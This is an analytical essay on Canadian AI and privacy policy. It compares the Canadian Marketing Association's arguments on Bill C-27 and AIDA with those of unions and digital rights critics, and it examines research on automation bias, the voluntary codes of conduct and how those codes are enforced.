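By 2026 the CMA was applying the argument for consistency to two federal privacy laws. In its July submission, the CMA asked for the Privacy Act's definitions to match those in Bill C-36, arguing that data now moves between government and business, as when a researcher uses Statistics Canada data to study consumers (Canadian Marketing Association, 2026). If the two laws had different definitions of when data stops being personal, a company could receive a dataset that was anonymous under one law but not the other.

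The CMA supported this by saying that people now deal with government and business "on the same terms". In 2023 it had argued almost the reverse, that Canada should keep separate privacy laws because a person's relationship with the state is vastly different from one with a company. The requests can be reconciled, since two laws can share definitions and still impose different duties. But the CMA also asked for a framework that would let government share data with private firms where there is a demonstrable public interest, with safeguards that depend on the risk and less reliance on consent. Unlike joining a loyalty program, giving information to the government is often compulsory, so this request needs a stronger justification than consistency.

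## The case for stricter rules and where the two sides part

Unions, digital rights advocates and civil liberties groups objected to AIDA because they thought it protected people too little. Two of these critics testified at the same hearing as the CMA, on 31 October 2023. They addressed AIDA directly, while the CMA discussed only privacy.

### The unions, Balsillie and the civil society groups

Siobhán Vipond spoke for the Canadian Labour Congress, whose 55 affiliated unions represent three million workers. According to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, she said many workers saw benefits in AI, but unions were worried about its use in hiring, discipline and surveillance. Their "number one demand" was more transparency and consultation when employers and governments introduce AI.

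Vipond objected that AIDA required firms to prevent harm only from high-impact systems, although other systems can also harm people or discriminate against them. The minister's amendments, published a few weeks later, partly addressed this by making employment decisions the first high-impact class. They might still have missed software that tracks how fast a warehouse worker moves, if the employer used it for supervision and not to decide pay or dismissal. Vipond also wanted the Act to prohibit conduct that harms groups as well as individuals, and to drop the requirement that the harm be "serious".

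She called the exemption for government and Crown corporations AIDA's "major deficiency". Federal bodies use AI in immigration, benefits claims, policing and military operations, she said, and the Act gave their employees no protection. A Treasury Board directive sets rules for automated decisions in federal departments, but the government can change it without Parliament's approval.

Vipond's other main complaint was that the AI and Data Commissioner would have been a senior official in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that promotes the AI industry. She argued that people whose job is to promote AI can't also be expected to police it, and she wanted an independent commissioner. This is a good objection, and meeting it would not have added any duties for marketers, though an independent commissioner might have enforced the bill's duties more strictly.

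Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry who founded the Centre for Digital Rights, told the committee that AIDA "needs to be scrapped completely". He criticized it for lacking an independent, expert regulator for automated decision systems and for leaving out any right to contest decisions made with AI, such as those on insurance, school admissions and credit scores. A right to contest goes further than the CPPA's right to an explanation, under which a rejected borrower would learn why the lender refused but might have no way to make it reconsider. Balsillie thought Parliament could repair the privacy part of the bill if it fixed every flaw. On AI, he wanted the government to start again with public consultation, then publish a white paper, then draft a law.

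Several civil society groups made the same demand four months later in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), which urged the committee to split AIDA from Bill C-27 and send it back for consultation and extensive redrafting. The signatories were OpenMedia, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, the Privacy and Access Council of Canada and six individuals, one of whom signed "reluctantly" because of the flawed process. They accused the government of not meaningfully consulting anyone outside the AI industry before it introduced AIDA, and they found its failure to consult First Nations most troubling. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce had also asked for the split, but it wanted a very different redraft.

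Balsillie and colleagues proposed amendments in case the committee went ahead anyway. The Commissioner would become an independent officer of Parliament who could receive complaints. A parliamentary committee would review the Act within a year and every three years after that. Firms would have to assess the human rights impact of all AI systems, in more detail where the risk was higher.

The last proposal would have affected marketers most. Even a firm using an adaptive survey would have had to write an assessment, however short. The rule could have caught harmful systems that nobody had thought to list, but it would also have produced a lot of paperwork about harmless ones, which the CMA feared from the CPPA.

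The CMA does not appear to have responded publicly to these proposals, so its side of the argument comes from its privacy brief, testimony, later submissions on AI and code of ethics.

### Human review as a reason for an exemption

The CMA wanted to drop the word "assists" from the CPPA's definition, which would have exempted any system whose advice a person has to approve. Whether that is safe depends on how often people catch the system's mistakes.

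In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. These specialists could check each suggestion against the image, while a clerk who sees only a credit score has much less to check it against.

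Other research fits the CMA's argument that software which guides staff is much like the written guidance they already use. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 participants, including civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. But this does not show that staff catch errors. A lender's clerk who trusts an algorithm no more than a human adviser could still follow its bad advice and wrongly reject an applicant.

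The CMA's later guidance makes its position less clear. The *CMA Accountability Checklists for AI in Marketing* (April 2025) state that "there is always a 'human in the loop'". This probably means that somebody monitors the system as a whole. It can't mean that a person approves each decision, because nobody approves each routed call or each version of an online ad. If it did mean that, the CMA's amendment would have removed almost all marketing AI from the CPPA's rules on automated decisions. Monitoring can reveal that a tool treats one group badly, but it does little for a particular customer whom the tool has misjudged.

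In her evidence, Vipond was especially worried about workplace processes with no human intervention, so she and the CMA agreed that full automation deserves special attention. They disagreed about whether the law should cover only full automation.

A lender could test whether its clerks defer to a scoring system by planting known errors among the scores and counting how many the clerks catch. Counting how often they overrule the system would not be enough, because a clerk who follows the score 98 times out of 100 may be deferring to it, or the score may be right that often. If the clerks caught nearly all the planted errors, an exemption for that tool would be reasonable. The mammography results are a strong reason not to exempt every tool in advance.

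### Regulation and innovation

Balsillie told the committee that the trade-off between privacy and innovation was "a false dichotomy". He argued that each new dataset makes a company's existing data more valuable, so the largest data holders keep pulling ahead and fewer new firms succeed. Limits on collecting data would weaken that advantage and force companies to compete on quality. He also thought people accept new technology more readily when they trust how it is governed.

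At the same hearing, Clodman similarly said the bill's two purposes, protecting personal information and enabling businesses to innovate, could be fulfilled "in harmony". Neither of them thought regulation itself was bad for innovation. The CMA objected to detailed rules. In its 2020 reply to the Privacy Commissioner, it warned that an overly prescriptive framework would impede new technologies and push AI activity to other jurisdictions.

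They also disagreed about who gains from AI. The Canadian Marketing Association's *Submission to the Competition Bureau* (June 2024) argued that AI was "democratizing innovation" by giving businesses of all sizes access to advanced analytics. Balsillie expected the gains to go to the companies with the most data. Both could be right, since a small business can rent an excellent model from a platform that keeps most of the data and profit. The CMA came close to admitting this when it urged the Bureau to consider carefully how start-ups and small firms could benefit, while recognizing established companies' investment in "extensive datasets".

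Balsillie's evidence was thin. He pointed to concentrated wealth and falling business dynamism, but cited no study showing that stricter rules would reverse either. One of the GDPR studies the CMA cited found that concentration had increased among web technology vendors. Balsillie also said that businesses move wherever the rules are weakest, which implies that strict rules do burden businesses. He could reply that rules that hurt some firms may still help the economy, but that is a weaker claim than that there is no trade-off.

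The CMA's recent statements don't support its warning very well either. In October 2025, when Canada still had no AI statute, it named insufficient AI literacy as one of the biggest obstacles to adoption. It says on its AI advocacy page that only 12% of Canadian businesses have adopted AI. An AI law that never took effect can't have directly caused the low rate, although uncertainty about future rules may have made some firms cautious.

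The same page contrasts the 12% with the 75% of "marketing professionals" who use generative AI every week. That comparison is shaky because the 12% is a share of businesses and the 75% is a share of people. In the October 2025 submission, the 75% described CMA members, who may be keener on AI than other marketers. The Canadian Marketing Association (2025) reported a survey of 126 members from October 2024. If the figure comes from that survey, the sample was small.

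Quebec is a better test because it already has rules for fully automated decisions. Researchers could compare AI use, investment and start-up rates among similar firms in Quebec and Ontario before and after those rules took effect. They would need to separate the cost of paperwork from revenue that firms lost because the law stopped a harmful use of data, since only the paperwork cost would support the CMA's case for simpler rules.

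### Industry codes in place of statute

The Canadian Marketing Association (CMA) has preferred industry codes to detailed AI law since at least 2020. That January, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for comments on how PIPEDA should regulate AI and received 86 submissions. The Office's proposals included a legal definition of AI and, as Mondaq reported, explicit rights to object to automated decisions and to have them explained. According to its own summary, the CMA replied that companies and regulators should work out the practical detail outside PIPEDA and in stages, starting with industry-written standards and codes. It also said AI raised questions of competition, human rights and employment law that needed more time. Around the same time, it asked the federal government to use its next throne speech to encourage self-regulation.

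By June 2024 the CMA was more specific. It told the Competition Bureau that AI needed a mix of "regulation, self-regulation and guidance", and it proposed three principles for an AI framework.

- **Transparency:** companies should tell consumers when they use AI in ways that are not obvious, for instance by labelling content.
- **Consent:** companies should ask first if people would not reasonably expect the use of AI or if it "could potentially cause real harm".
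- **Fairness:** companies may aim travel offers at likely travellers, but should not systematically exclude an ethnic group from offers.

The consent principle is surprisingly strict, given that the CMA had objected eight months earlier to the word "could" in the CPPA's rule on explanations. But its heading is narrower than its text. The heading requires consent only for uses that are both unexpected and risky, so a company could read the principle broadly or narrowly.

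The CMA then wrote its own rules on AI, announcing a new chapter of its code in April 2025 in *The latest CMA Code updates* (2025). The 2020 edition of the *Canadian Marketing Code of Ethics & Standards* had no such chapter. In the current edition, the chapter has eight headings: human oversight, transparency, bias and fairness, explainability, data privacy and security, ethical considerations, performance monitoring, and accountability. The CMA recommends that firms continually audit their systems for bias, correct the problems they find, and require outside AI suppliers to follow the same principles.

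Nearly all of the AI chapter of the CMA's code is optional. The code defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as "not compulsory but strongly encouraged", and the AI chapter never uses "must". Two clauses use "shall", which the code does not define. One covers compliance with privacy law, and the other covers collecting no more data than necessary and using it only for its stated purpose. PIPEDA's principles already require both. The CMA has written compulsory clauses elsewhere in the code, such as one in the chapter on children and teenagers that says marketers must keep location tracking off by default.

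The CMA's clause on explanations shows how much it will recommend when the recommendation is not binding. Firms "should be prepared to explain how AI-driven decisions that affect consumers are made", including the factors and the logic behind them. The clause is not limited to significant or fully automated decisions. It is much closer to the Privacy Commissioner's 2023 proposal, which the CMA called "completely impractical", than to the CMA's own amendment. A general account of how a system works is easier to give than an explanation of each result, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the CMA's argument that such a duty is unworkable for most firms is hard to reconcile with recommending something like it to all of them.

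The six checklists, each with 16 items, turn the principles into tasks for brands, marketing and public relations agencies, publishers and platforms, technology providers, data providers, and media agencies. A brand is supposed to label AI-generated content, let customers opt out of AI-driven marketing and obtain "explicit consent for AI data usage". That last item is stricter than the CMA's position in its 2024 submission that asking for consent was unnecessary when, for example, an app recommends films based on what the customer has watched. Someone at the firm signs the checklist for each campaign, and the firm keeps the records and reviews them every quarter. The instructions do not tell firms to send anything to the CMA or to an outside auditor.

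### How the CMA enforces its code

Members agree to follow the code when they join and again each year. Enforcement begins with a consumer complaint. The CMA then contacts the organization and tries to mediate. If a member does not reply within 30 days or satisfy the complainant within 90, the CMA writes to seek compliance. If the CMA is still not satisfied that the member has made its best efforts, it refers the case to an independent party for mediation. If that fails, an independent panel of at least three people holds a hearing and recommends a resolution or corrective action to the CMA's board. The 2020 edition had almost the same steps, so the CMA added AI to the code without adding any way to check on it.

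This procedure suits a customer who never received a parcel. It works less well for AI, because people can't complain about a system they don't know about, and the clause on telling them about it is optional. A firm that ignores a "should" clause has arguably not violated the code. The code does not specify penalties or require the CMA to publish the outcome of a case. The later steps apply only to members, so a non-member can ignore the CMA's letter.

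The process also leaves the final decision with the industry, because the independent panel only makes recommendations to the association's board. Ad Standards, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, uses councils that operate independently of it and include public representatives. The CMA's code does not say whether its panel must include anyone from outside the industry. The CMA's *Ethics and Standards Committee* page shows that the committee overseeing the code also advises on the association's lobbying. This is common for a trade association, but it is a reason for governments to be cautious about using the code as a model.

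The Labour Congress rejected self-regulation of AI. When a member asked about the minister's voluntary code of conduct for AI, Vipond answered that "any time we go into voluntary we get into trouble". Her colleague Chris Roberts said industry self-regulation was "precisely not what we need" and called for clear rules in statute and regulation. The government kept recruiting signatories, and its *Eight organizations to join Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct* (2024) announced another group that May. Signing the code is weak evidence that a company has changed its practices.

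The CMA reasonably answers that an association can update a code every year, while Parliament may take several years to pass a law. Bill C-27 shows how slow and uncertain legislation can be. The CMA also never claimed that codes could deal with everyone. It told the Competition Bureau that the law already prohibits deceptive uses of AI, such as deepfakes and phishing that mimics a brand, and urged the Bureau to enforce it.

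Clodman herself made the best argument for legal penalties. A member asked whether companies could be trusted to judge when they had a legitimate interest in using data without consent. She replied that a company that got it wrong would face significant fines, orders from the Commissioner, damage to its reputation and possibly a private lawsuit, which she called "very significant incentives for companies to get it right". The CMA's code provides only one of these incentives, the damage to reputation.

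The CPPA contained a compromise that would have let organizations write detailed codes of practice and submit them to the Privacy Commissioner for approval. When a member asked whether the CMA would submit a code, Clodman said the association had not made a final decision. An approved version of the AI chapter would have answered much of the Labour Congress's objection if the Commissioner could insist on "must" where the CMA had written "should".

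The CMA could strengthen its case by publishing the number and outcomes of the AI complaints it receives. Better still, an outside auditor could check whether members disclose their use of AI and test for bias more often than similar non-members. If members do both more often, governments could reasonably leave low-risk marketing to the code. Decisions about credit, insurance or jobs would still need enforceable rights, because people who are wrongly refused need a remedy even if most companies behave well.

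### The shift towards adoption and training

In October 2025, the CMA asked the government for a national AI framework but gave more space to promoting AI. It said "an enabling approach, rather than overly prescriptive regulation" would bring the widest benefits, and it praised its own industry-led approach for keeping pace with technology. Its most detailed requests were for a national training program and a tax credit of up to 30% for investors in Canadian AI.

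Part of this change reflects the different questions the CMA was answering. In 2020 the Privacy Commissioner was asking about legal rights, while in 2025 the government was asking how to build a national AI strategy. The CMA's basic view of regulation has hardly changed. It still wants flexible principles and little prescription, but how much it says about individual consumers' rights has changed. The submission offers the code's principles to the government as a benchmark but lists only five of the eight headings, leaving out explainability, privacy and security, and performance monitoring. The CMA may only have been shortening the list, but a government that adopted this version would have had no principle on explaining decisions to the people they affect.

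The CMA also has a financial interest in training. It said its digital marketing program, which receives federal funding, had trained more than 1,500 marketers and supported over 700 small and medium-sized firms in its first year. It also said it could expand its AI training to thousands of workers "with appropriate federal support". Its advocacy page now calls the CMA a "ready and proven delivery partner" for the government's plan to raise business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Training could help companies use AI more carefully, and the CMA's proposed program does include responsible use. But training can't give people a way to challenge a company that uses AI badly, which is what the Labour Congress and Balsillie were asking for.
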